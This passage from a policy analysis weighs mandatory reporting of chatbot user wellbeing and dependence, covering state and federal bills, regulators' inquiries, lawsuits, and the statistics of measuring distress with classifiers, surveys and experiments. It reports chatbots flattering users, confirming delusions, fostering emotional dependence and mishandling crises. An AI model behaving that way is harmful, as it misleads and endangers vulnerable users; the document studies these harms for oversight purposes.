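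Two companies that counted the same thing could still get different results if they set their classifiers differently. In the study of delusional conversations, the language model scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a given behavior. The researchers usually counted messages that scored seven or more, but for some behaviors they required a nine to reduce false alarms. If a company raised its cutoff for dependence from seven to nine, it would report fewer dependent users even if its users had not changed.

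Supporters therefore want someone other than the companies to set the definitions. The People-First bill would assign this to the attorney general. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, recommends standardized reports that include how often a chatbot detected a crisis, missed one or raised a false alarm, and how long it took to hand the user over to other help. The number of missed crises is among the figures that the referral counts in California and Oregon lack.

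Comparisons on a common test can be useful. JCOTS cites a study of simulated mental health emergencies among adolescents, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2% of the time. The researchers could run this test without company data, but they would have needed it to rank the same products by how many teenagers depend on them.

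This argument also depends on the assumption that no single company has a reason to arrange common definitions. That is mostly right, because a company can't be sure how it would rank and would prefer a definition that suits its own product. But a company that expected to do well might want the comparison, and OpenAI has already publicly released its MentalHealthBench, though that benchmark tests only models.

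### Reporting would give later rules an evidence base

States are making rules for chatbots before anyone knows which rules work. JCOTS counts almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. Many of the bills require chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. But the people Data & Society interviewed generally knew this already and found the conversations comforting anyway, so Oduro doubts that reminders are the best way to prevent harm.

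Eric Lin, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, told Mills Rodrigo that Washington's law would offer a chance to learn whether such measures are effective. Learning that requires measuring the outcome. If companies reported dependence by state, using a shared definition, researchers could compare the change in Washington with the change in states without such a law.

JCOTS wants Virginia to plan for this kind of learning. Under its proposals, companies would file an assessment of emotional and relational risks with the state's behavioral health department. They would report adverse incidents to that department and the health department, including how many crisis referrals they made, in what circumstances, and any inappropriate responses to people in crisis. They would also submit an annual report on users' complaints. Local mental health agencies would collect data on crises associated with digital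 harms, so the state would have some figures that didn't come from the companies.

After one year, JCOTS would review the data, tell legislators how good it was and what it showed, and recommend improvements. If one company counted every helpline message as a referral while another counted each user once, the review could catch the difference early, and legislators could fix the definition before companies reported useless figures for years. One year would be too short to show a trend, though, and JCOTS doesn't propose ending the reporting duty if the data turns out to be worthless.

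Requiring reports is a modest step in that it doesn't make companies change their products. Someone still has to read the reports, and JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law effectively. JCOTS doesn't think reporting is enough, and also recommends break reminders every two hours and default models with limited sycophancy.

### Who should see the data

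JCOTS studied two bills that came before Virginia's legislature in 2026. HB 635 would have required companies to publish quarterly reports on metrics such as how often a chatbot directed people to mental health resources, along with a public catalog of incidents. SB 796 would have required companies to report deaths, suicide attempts and other severe harm to the attorney general within 15 days. JCOTS's own proposals send the reports to state agencies, so the public would depend on those agencies to release the data. This fits poorly with JCOTS's complaint about a lack of public information.

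Other supporters are divided too.

| Who | What companies would report | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Adler | Mental health risks, perhaps quarterly | The public |
| Winters and colleagues | Risks of serious harm, emotional dependence and compulsive usage, at least quarterly | The public |
| Georgetown Law | Safety data, with consistent criteria over time | The public |
| Attorneys General | Incidents, complaint statistics and safety test results | The public |
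| | Child safety assessments | Auditors and regulators |
| Oduro | High-risk events and aggregate figures on crises | Attorneys general or another agency |
| Stanford | Performance evaluations and safety protocols | Not specified |
| JCOTS | Risk assessments, incidents and complaints | State agencies |

Support for more disclosure is broader than support for publishing wellbeing metrics, because many of these supporters are asking for other information. The attorneys general, for instance, asked for incident logs and complaint statistics, but not for the share of users who were distressed or dependent.

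The division over who should see the data is only partial. Data & Society has endorsed the People-First model bill, which would make the data public. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in July 2026, according to EPIC (2026), and Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* reports that legislators in seven states have introduced the bill this year.

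Who should receive the metrics depends partly on which argument one finds convincing. Confidential reports could give legislators the evidence they need for later rules, perhaps in more detail than companies would publish. But they would do little to help a parent choose between two chatbots, and they would not satisfy Adler's demand for proof, because the public would have to take a regulator's word instead of a company's.

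## The case for other remedies or for no mandate

Many opponents of a publication mandate agree that chatbots harm some of their users. Some want the state to regulate the product itself, since a company can publish an alarming percentage and leave the chatbot unchanged. Others think regulators and researchers could do more with detailed, confidential data than the public could with a few figures. Industry groups and one technology think tank argue that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write good rules, or that the rules would cost too much.

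### Regulating the product

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, made the general case against disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that it usually fails because too many people have to do their part. Lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must present it clearly, and ordinary people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people accept software terms and sign mortgage papers without reading them, and every new notice competes with the others for their attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep choosing disclosure anyway because it costs the state little, provokes less opposition than a ban and looks like action.

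California's SB 243 is a good example of the point about lawmakers. The legislature dropped the independent audits in the draft and kept a yearly count of crisis referrals, which is cheap to produce. Few teenagers will look up that count when choosing a chatbot, and it wouldn't help them choose.

Supporters of publication can reply that the figures are not mainly for users. A quarterly dependence figure could influence a company through journalists, investors, attorneys general and its own managers, and only a few of them need to read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is therefore strongest against the hope that parents will compare chatbots by their figures. Disclosure rules also have not stopped California from going further. In September 2026 the state enacted a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent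 audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The most ambitious alternative would treat companion chatbots somewhat like drugs. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, notes that US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend a medical use. She would have them consider a product's effects on health instead. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion chatbot stays within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. If a product already on the market proved unsafe, a regulator could recall it, often through a remote software update like those used to fix connected cars.

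Bernstein expects regulators to force recalls only rarely. Makers of cars and medical devices recall most faulty products voluntarily, because they know the regulator could force them to. A company could also bring a recalled chatbot back once it was safe. She argues that proposals to ban companion chatbots for minors already work like recalls, and that people might resist them less if they saw them that way.

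Her best argument is that a company that makes its chatbot less engaging may lose users to rivals that don't, so no company can safely act alone. A safety standard would bind all of them at once, while publication might embarrass only the company with the worst figure.

Speed is a serious problem for pre-market approval. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) says drugs take about nine years to reach the market and medical devices about seven. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Unless approval were far faster than it is for drugs, companies would have to update their models far less often, which would delay improvements such as better replies to people in crisis.

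Bernstein says enforcing the framework also requires mandatory reporting, because a regulator can't act on harms it hasn't heard about. Companies might report adverse effects and the hours people spend with a chatbot. A company could hardly prove that its product doesn't displace human relationships without some measure of dependence, so Bernstein's regulator would need much the same figures that supporters of a mandate want published.

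New York's new act avoids this difficulty by regulating what a chatbot may do with a minor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 unsafe features. Some are things that nobody defends, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Others are common in ordinary chatbots:

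- suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions
- flattering the user
- asking about the user's feelings unprompted
- using personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier

An operator may offer these features only to people it has verified are adults. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court could order the company to give up its profits or destroy data.

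A transcript is enough to show a violation of such a rule, for example if a chatbot tells a 13-year-old that it will be sad when she leaves. Nobody has to estimate how many teenagers depend on chatbots. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), more than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill.

A ban on features can also block helpful replies. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts, the act may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the act could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. It is also unclear whether a single stray reply would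 count as a violation.

Supporters of publication can point out that the act requires no reports from operators. The attorney general will run a website for complaints, so by the end of 2027 New York will know how many it has received. It probably won't know whether fewer teenagers depend on chatbots or whether teenagers have simply found a way past the age checks. A dependence indicator broken down by age and state would help show whether teenage dependence had fallen, if it didn't rely on the ages users give.

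Lawsuits are another way to change the product. Winters and colleagues argue that chatbot makers should be liable for injuries, as the maker of a faulty airbag is. Litigation seems to have had an effect already. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, and that Character.AI and Meta have both barred minors from their AI chatbots. In March 2026, the jury in the first social media addiction trial found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor. Bernstein notes that the verdict concerned defective design, not speech. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

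In a liability case, a court can examine one person's injury in detail without an agreed metric for everyone else. But a lawsuit usually comes after the injury, and someone has to connect the injury to the chatbot. Liability also does little about mild, widespread harm, since a person who loses three hours of sleep a week is unlikely to sue. And a company may be unable to pay. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and that a would-be buyer has bid $10 million for assets that include its app and people's past conversations.

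Published figures could help plaintiffs show what a company knew and when, which is one reason to expect companies to resist publishing them. Winters and colleagues include a duty to publish in their model bill and don't treat publication as an alternative to accountability for injuries.

### Giving regulators and researchers the data

Researchers could investigate why people become dependent on a chatbot, which a published percentage can't explain. With access to conversations, users' ages and a record of product changes, they could check, for example, whether dependence rose among people who received a new memory feature. A company can't publish that much detail without endangering its users' privacy. Officials can also ask follow-up questions and demand documents. EU law already lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms.

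The largest American attempt began in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test and monitor their chatbots for negative effects on children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from engagement, which few companies would volunteer to disclose publicly. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

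Nine months later, the study was still unpublished. In June, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson expected the study to give lawmakers empirical evidence in a debate dominated by anecdotes. He said it would also inform the FTC's enforcement strategy, though the agency would be cautious at first. The FTC has since begun the investigation reported in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, but Anthropic was not among the seven recipients of the 2025 orders.

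Supporters of publication can fairly object to the delay. Oregon and Washington, for example, passed their chatbot bills in early 2026 without the evidence that the FTC had demanded the previous autumn. An agency can also change its priorities, and outsiders can't tell what evidence it has left unused.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, was quicker and more open. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to four companies that offer AI companions, asking how they had protected children from July to September that year. Companies that failed to comply faced possible penalties of up to $825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*. In March 2026 eSafety published a summary, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

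| Company | Trust and safety staff | Confirmed user reports about self-harm, worldwide | Pointed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 642 | Yes | Age checks; no chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 6.5 | 28 | No | Ended free access |
| Nomi | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | 2 | No | Promised further age checks |
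| Chub AI | None | No figure; its terms did not mention self-harm | No | Withdrew |

The simplest facts in the summary are the most useful. Character.AI had by far the most reports about self-harm, so a table of report counts alone would have made it look the most dangerous. But it was also the most popular of the four apps among Australian children and the only one that directed users to help. Readers can understand that last fact without a classifier or an agreed definition of dependence.

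eSafety treats the later changes as positive results of a process that revealed gaps in safety. The dates make the notices' effect less certain. The regulator's own findings say that Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the notices went out, although earlier contact with eSafety may have prompted the decision. Chai said it was offering no free access as of 8 March 2026, the day before most of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect. Character.AI was facing lawsuits in the United States. The notices may have contributed to all of these changes, but the threat of binding rules or damages is at least as plausible an explanation.

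The questions in the notices were also mainly about safeguards, not about how users were faring. To learn about children's habits, eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 and found that 8% had used an AI companion. Among those who had used any AI companion or assistant, 22% had chatted with it about their feelings or challenges in their life. Regulators can therefore learn some things by surveying the public, without data from companies, although a survey of this size would include very few people with rare problems such as psychosis.

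Rep. Balint's proposed federal *Addictive Design Act* would also require chatbot companies to give necessary and relevant data to researchers with government grants to study how chatbots affect young people's mental health. A company that refused could face a penalty of up to $10 million. The bill would bar companies from offering minors chatbots with addictive features, which under the bill include typing bubbles, avatars and conversations of more than two hours.

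Researchers with this kind of access would probably learn more about causes than they could from any quarterly percentage. But the bill authorizes only $3 million for the research and covers only people under 18, so it would leave out the adults in OpenAI's estimates. Studies also end when their funding does, whereas a law could make companies publish the same metric every quarter for years. A law could require companies both to publish a few percentages and to give researchers conversation-level data, but companies would then bear the cost of both.

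### Waiting, or asking for less

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective rules. But she warns against rushing and against reusing ideas from social media, such as age checks for everyone, content restrictions and bans. She wants lawmakers to focus on "transparency, targeted safeguards, and empowering parents."

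She recommends a different kind of transparency from publishing wellbeing metrics, including disclosure of paid content so that users can recognize advertising. She also favors parental controls that families can easily find and understand, clear definitions, more research funding, measures for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, and a signal from a child's device that tells apps the user is underage. She advises lawmakers not to promote an "addiction" narrative or scapegoat sycophancy.

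Her objection to the addiction narrative also has some force against dependence indicators. A law that made companies count dependent users would have to define which kinds of attachment are harmful, and the evidence is mixed. Bernstein, who favors strict regulation, cites research that found some benefits from moderate chatbot use but increased loneliness from heavy, long-term use. She also cites a study of students who used the companion app Replika, 3% of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A metric that counted every strong attachment as a problem could push companies to discourage conversations that help suicidal users.

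Supporters of publication reply that unsettled science is a reason to collect data. This is persuasive if the data can help settle the question, but less so if each company publishes a share of "attached" users that nobody can interpret and that reporters then treat as a count of victims.

Industry groups also object to how lawmakers define the products they want to regulate. TechNet criticized the July 2025 draft of SB 243 as overbroad. Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the bill, replied that the state could protect vulnerable people and keep the technology's benefits, according to PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues*. His reply didn't settle which products the definition covers.

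A wellbeing metric could change greatly depending on how the law defines the users it covers. Suppose that 0.15% of a general assistant's users are dependent on it, and that all of them are among the 5% who use it as a companion. The company would report 0.15% if the law covered all users and 3% if it covered only companion users. Both figures would be correct, but a reader comparing the assistant with a dedicated companion app would need the second.

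Differing state rules would add to the cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* found chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. If each state defined dependence in its own way, a company might have to run several classifiers over the same conversations and publish several conflicting figures. This is a strong argument against leaving definitions to each state, but not against a single federal definition or an agreement among states to use the same one.

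The objection that a mandate would burden small companies is harder to answer. Suppose a company with seven employees, like Nomi, wants to estimate dependence without relying on a classifier. If the true share is 0.15%, reading the chats of 10,000 randomly chosen users would turn up about 15 cases, though chance could easily make the count 7 or 23. At five minutes per user, the reading would take 833 hours. To repeat it every quarter, the company would need more than one and a half full-time readers. A companion app might have a higher share of dependent users, in which case a smaller sample would be enough.

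Bernstein answers the general complaint about cost by saying companies already collect such data for advertising and training their models. This is probably true of OpenAI and Meta, but it is less true of the small apps in Australia. Chub AI told eSafety that it didn't look for self-harm in users' messages and had no error rates for any of its detection tools. Nomi said it had stopped recording error rates.

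Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as Minnesota's social media law does. But the two companies that reported no dedicated safety staff to eSafety were small, so an exemption might leave out some of the riskiest products. A better compromise would be to require prevalence estimates only from large companies and ask small ones plain questions like eSafety's, such as whether the app points suicidal users to help.

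In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Google has been drafting state chatbot legislation and that tech companies are trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their key products. The Tech Oversight Project recommended New York's bill partly because, it said, the industry had not written it.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examines bills that limit when a company must apply extra rules for children. The disclosure requirements in Hawaii's bill depend on "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Some safety advocates say such wording would let companies ignore people who are probably minors but haven't said so. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objects to the provisions for different reasons. If a law used such a test for wellbeing metrics, a company's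 figures for minors would omit many teenagers who had lied about their age.

McQue's findings are a good reason to examine industry's proposed definitions closely, but they don't show that industry's objections are wrong. The ambiguity TechNet identified is real, and so are the costs small companies would face. But a law with a narrow definition, covering only dedicated companion apps, would require no figures on the people in OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, because those estimates came from a general-purpose assistant.

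### The factual questions behind the disagreement

People will still disagree about how much risk to accept and how far to trust companies or the state. But much of the dispute depends on four questions that evidence can help answer:

- Can companies measure distress and dependence accurately enough for the figures to mean something? Bernstein's approval process needs this as much as publication does. New York's ban on particular features and lawsuits over individual injuries need it much less.
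- Does publishing a figure change what a company does? If it rarely does, the case for product rules becomes stronger. If it often does, publication might achieve a good deal without anyone having to decide which features to ban.
- Can companies improve the figure without improving users' lives? The easier this is, the stronger the case for giving auditors, regulators or researchers access to the underlying data.
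- What would a mandate cost in law and privacy? Companies may challenge it as compelled speech, and someone has to analyze intimate conversations to produce the figures, even if only a regulator ever sees them.

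## Whether wellbeing and dependence can be measured well enough to publish

AI companies could already publish reliable figures on how long people use chatbots, and rough trends in how many show signs of distress. They can't yet say how many people a chatbot has made dependent or unhappy. A company can study how users are faring by running classifiers over users' chats, analyzing patterns of use, surveying users or running experiments. Only experiments can show how the chatbot affects people, and they are the slowest method.

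### Classifiers run over chats

Most classifiers for this work are language models given written instructions, so a company can check millions of chats cheaply without any employee reading them.

In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names. They concentrated on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Among about 6,000 of these users who mostly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

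The researchers also matched about 400 users' chats to their survey answers. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real but doesn't show that those people were worse off.

Anthropic's 2.9% figure for emotional conversations only counted topics, but the company later looked for something closer to harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential," the risk that the chatbot would distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One example is a chatbot confirming that a user's relatives and the government are spying on them. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone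 in an acute crisis.

Anthropic checked its classifiers against human ratings on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe," and the two were within one level of each other over 95% of the time. That is a weak test, because if 1 conversation in 300 is severe, a program that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level 99.7% of the time on ordinary traffic. Anthropic's test set may have contained a much larger share of severe cases, but the 95% figure still doesn't measure how often the classifiers call a harmless conversation severe. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against treating their rates as precise.

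Anthropic also analyzed each conversation separately, so it would have missed someone who came back forty times a day with small decisions. Dependence often takes this form. OpenAI linked conversations to accounts, so it could follow people over three months, but this requires keeping more information about each person.

Classifiers can also detect only what people choose to type. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Anthropic found that worrying signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have been in more trouble or become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell what caused the increase, and a company that reported such a trend every quarter would face the same difficulty.

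Long conversations also produce more false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and a company counts any conversation with at least one flagged message. A harmless conversation of 10 messages then has a 1% chance of being counted, and one of 500 messages has a 39% chance. Phang and colleagues used this rule in part of their work and adjusted for the bias in a further analysis. Without an adjustment, a company's measure of dependence would partly reflect how much people talk.

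### Counting rare signs

Even a very good classifier has trouble with rare signs, because almost all the users it checks are unaffected and could be flagged by mistake. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are dependent on it. The classifier catches 90% of these people, which is its sensitivity. Its specificity is the share of unaffected users it correctly leaves unflagged.

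| | Specificity 99.9% (false alarm rate 0.1%) | Specificity 99.5% (false alarm rate 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of users the company reports | 0.235% | 0.63% |
| Real cases among flagged users | 57% | 21% |

A specificity of 99.5% would be excellent for most purposes, but here it makes dependence look four times as common as it is. A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the figure:

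true prevalence = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the better classifier, this is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which comes to 0.0015, or 0.15%. The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator corrects for the cases the classifier missed.

The correction only works if the company knows the specificity very accurately. If the true share is 0.15% and the company believes the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the corrected figure will be 0.26% when the real rate is 0.2%, and 0.09% when it is 0.05%.

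To measure these error rates, clinicians have to label a sample of users without seeing the classifier's output. In a random sample of 10,000 users, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false alarms, though chance could easily make the number 5 or 15. The sample would also contain only about 15 real cases, too few to measure sensitivity well.

Sampling flagged and unflagged users separately is more efficient. If clinicians read the chats of 1,000 flagged users, they can estimate the share of real cases among them to within about three percentage points. Missed cases are harder to find. In the example there are 150 among nearly a million unflagged users, or about 1 in 6,650, so clinicians would have to concentrate on people whose chats scored just below the cutoff. They would still overlook some cases with scores close to zero, so the company would probably overestimate the share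 of real cases it flags and report too few cases.

All this work has to be redone when the classifier changes, and preferably when the chatbot changes too. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which calls for external oversight of chatbots, recommends mandatory reporting of false positive and false negative rates. Without these rates, an outsider can't correct a company's figure or judge how far to trust it.

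Trends are more reliable than levels because a steady false alarm rate adds the same amount every quarter. Percentage changes can still mislead. If the real share doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%, the reported share would rise by 57% with the better classifier and 21% with the worse one.

### Deciding what counts as a case

These calculations treat the clinicians' labels as correct, but clinicians often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), experts who sorted messages into types of mental health crisis had an average kappa of 0.553. One language model agreed with itself at 0.94 over three runs, so it was consistent but not necessarily right. Moore and colleagues labeled the chats of people who had been through delusional episodes,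 and their kappa was 0.613 with one another and 0.566 with their model.

Such disagreements can change a published figure substantially. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a test set of 94 messages, 18 of which counted as crises under the reference labels, which favored the more experienced of two raters. Under the other rater's labels, 26 did. The same proportional difference in live traffic would raise a prevalence of 0.15% to 0.22%.

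Written rules can help resolve disagreements. In that project's pilot, every disagreement on one of the main checks came from two questions of definition, which a clinician later settled in writing. A regulator could write such definitions for a whole industry.

However, in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists disagreed when rating 360 chatbot replies about mental health, even though they used the same instructions. Their agreement on a similar scale was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical frameworks. A regulator could get consistent figures by choosing one framework, but many competent psychiatrists would think the figures were wrong.

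Raters seem to agree more when the questions are narrow. In *DistressBench* (2026), three people judged whether chatbot replies met specific yes-or-no criteria, and their overall kappa was 0.640. The average kappa across dimensions was lower, at 0.434, mostly because some criteria were nearly always met or nearly always unmet. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 to 0.82 between AI judges and a consensus of clinicians on how safely chatbots handled suicide risk.

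Both projects judged chatbots' replies, and users' states of mind are probably harder to judge. Still, clinicians are more likely to agree on whether someone wrote that they plan to kill themselves this week than on whether that person is "at risk." Similarly, a company can count users who say they can't get through the day without the chatbot more reliably than users who are "too attached."

Error rates can also differ between languages and ages. Phang and colleagues analyzed only English conversations, and Moore and colleagues left out eight chat logs in other languages. Suppose a classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1% in English and 0.5% in Thai. Based on the table above, Thai speakers would look almost three times as dependent as English speakers even if both groups were equally dependent. A classifier could also misread a 14-year-old who writes that she will literally die if she fails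 math, when she is probably exaggerating. A company would need separate validation for minors, and it often doesn't know which users are minors.

### Patterns of use

Companies already record when people log on and how long they stay. Publishing these figures requires no judgment about anyone's state of mind. However, an average can fall even while the heaviest users spend more time. Suppose 990 of an app's 1,000 users chat for 10 minutes a day and the other 10 for six hours, an average of 13.5 minutes. A year later, the 990 chat for 8 minutes and the 10 for nine hours. The average has fallen to 13.3 minutes, so the company could truthfully announce that people are spending less time on its app on average. Publishing the 99.5th percentile as well would reveal the rise from six hours to nine.

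The link between heavy use and wellbeing is less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it. But *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of people who use Character.AI, found that heavier users generally had higher wellbeing. The exception was people who used it for companionship. They had lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively, and hours of use alone can't distinguish them from other heavy users.

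How long someone has used a chatbot may be more informative than how much they use it each day. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. People with older accounts benefited more, but people who had spent more time on it each day did not. This is only one result, but a company could break down its usage figures by account age at almost no cost.

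Habitual use isn't unique to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. A month later, the word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

Behavior can sometimes reveal attachment more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), people could say goodbye to a chatbot after a month of conversations, though doing so took extra time. Forty-four percent did, and they reported being much sadder about conversations ending than those who didn't. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot, so some goodbyes may just have been polite.

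### Questionnaires

Users can report what logs don't record, such as whether they are lonely or have stopped seeing friends. Psychologists have well-tested questionnaires for loneliness and life satisfaction. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve wellbeing, suggests sending these questionnaires to willing users days or weeks after a conversation.

People often like things that aren't good for them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that published user satisfaction as a wellbeing metric could therefore report an improvement even though its chatbot had become more harmful.

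Questionnaires about dependence are less well established. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing ones with young adults' own accounts of their dependence and found that the two didn't match, particularly on time spent. One item asks whether people would like to use chatbots in their job, which an ambitious worker could agree with without having a problem. Another asks whether they feel anxious or upset when they can't use a chatbot, which is much closer to what a regulator would want to know.

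The choice of definition can change the measured rate of dependence more than a hundredfold. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign that dependence is forming. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment. The two groups were different, but most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted, so the same users could produce both figures.

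Survey results also depend on who answers. If 2% of users are dependent, and 10% of them reply to a survey but only 5% of other users do, dependent users will make up 3.9% of the replies. OpenAI's survey in the 2025 study got 4,076 responses to a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, although it asked about a voice mode that was at first available only on phones. A company could do better by choosing people at random, paying them to reply and publishing the response rate. It could also use its data on how much each person uses the product to check whether the people who replied were typical.

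### Telling cause from selection

Suppose 2% of a companion app's users are severely lonely, compared with 1% of the general public. The app may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have been twice as likely to download it. The app may even be helping, if 3% of its users were severely lonely when they joined. Even an accurate prevalence estimate can't distinguish these cases.

Selection and harm can also occur together. In Phang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT study, people who socialized less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more, and people who used it more tended to have a larger drop in socializing. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research that found a similar loop, in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely and then became more cut off from others.

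Following the same people over time helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained heavily engaged with the chatbots had lower wellbeing, after adjusting for their initial wellbeing, and spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so some people may have turned to chatbots because they already had less company, for example after a friend moved away. Also, 63% of the original group dropped out, and the most intensive users were less likely to return.

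Random assignment solves the selection problem. When a company chooses a large holdout at random, the holdout and the other users contain nearly the same share of people who were already lonely, grieving or ill.

Suppose both groups answer the same questionnaire a few months after an update, and 2.0% of the holdout and 2.4% of the other users are severely lonely. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the update caused the extra 0.4 percentage points. The remaining 2.0% may reflect who uses the product, or harm that the old version also causes.

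The company has to survey everyone it assigned to a group, including people who have since left. Otherwise, an update that drove unhappy users away would appear to have improved wellbeing. It should also be wary of using a classifier to compare the groups, because a warmer chatbot may lead people to reveal more distress without causing any.

The size of the holdout depends on what the company measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% in the share of users showing a rare sign, it would need about 290,000 people in each group. ChatGPT could do this with a tiny fraction of its users, but most companion apps could not. For average loneliness, the company would need only about 1,600 replies per group to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

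Phang and colleagues think users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. That would limit a holdout to volunteers, but the comparison would still be fair if the company randomly assigned them to groups.

### What the experiments have found

OpenAI and MIT ran the four-week study as a randomized trial. Fang and colleagues assigned people to one of nine groups, each combining a way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

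For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Loneliness and dependence can therefore move in opposite directions, so a company that published only one of them could mislead readers.

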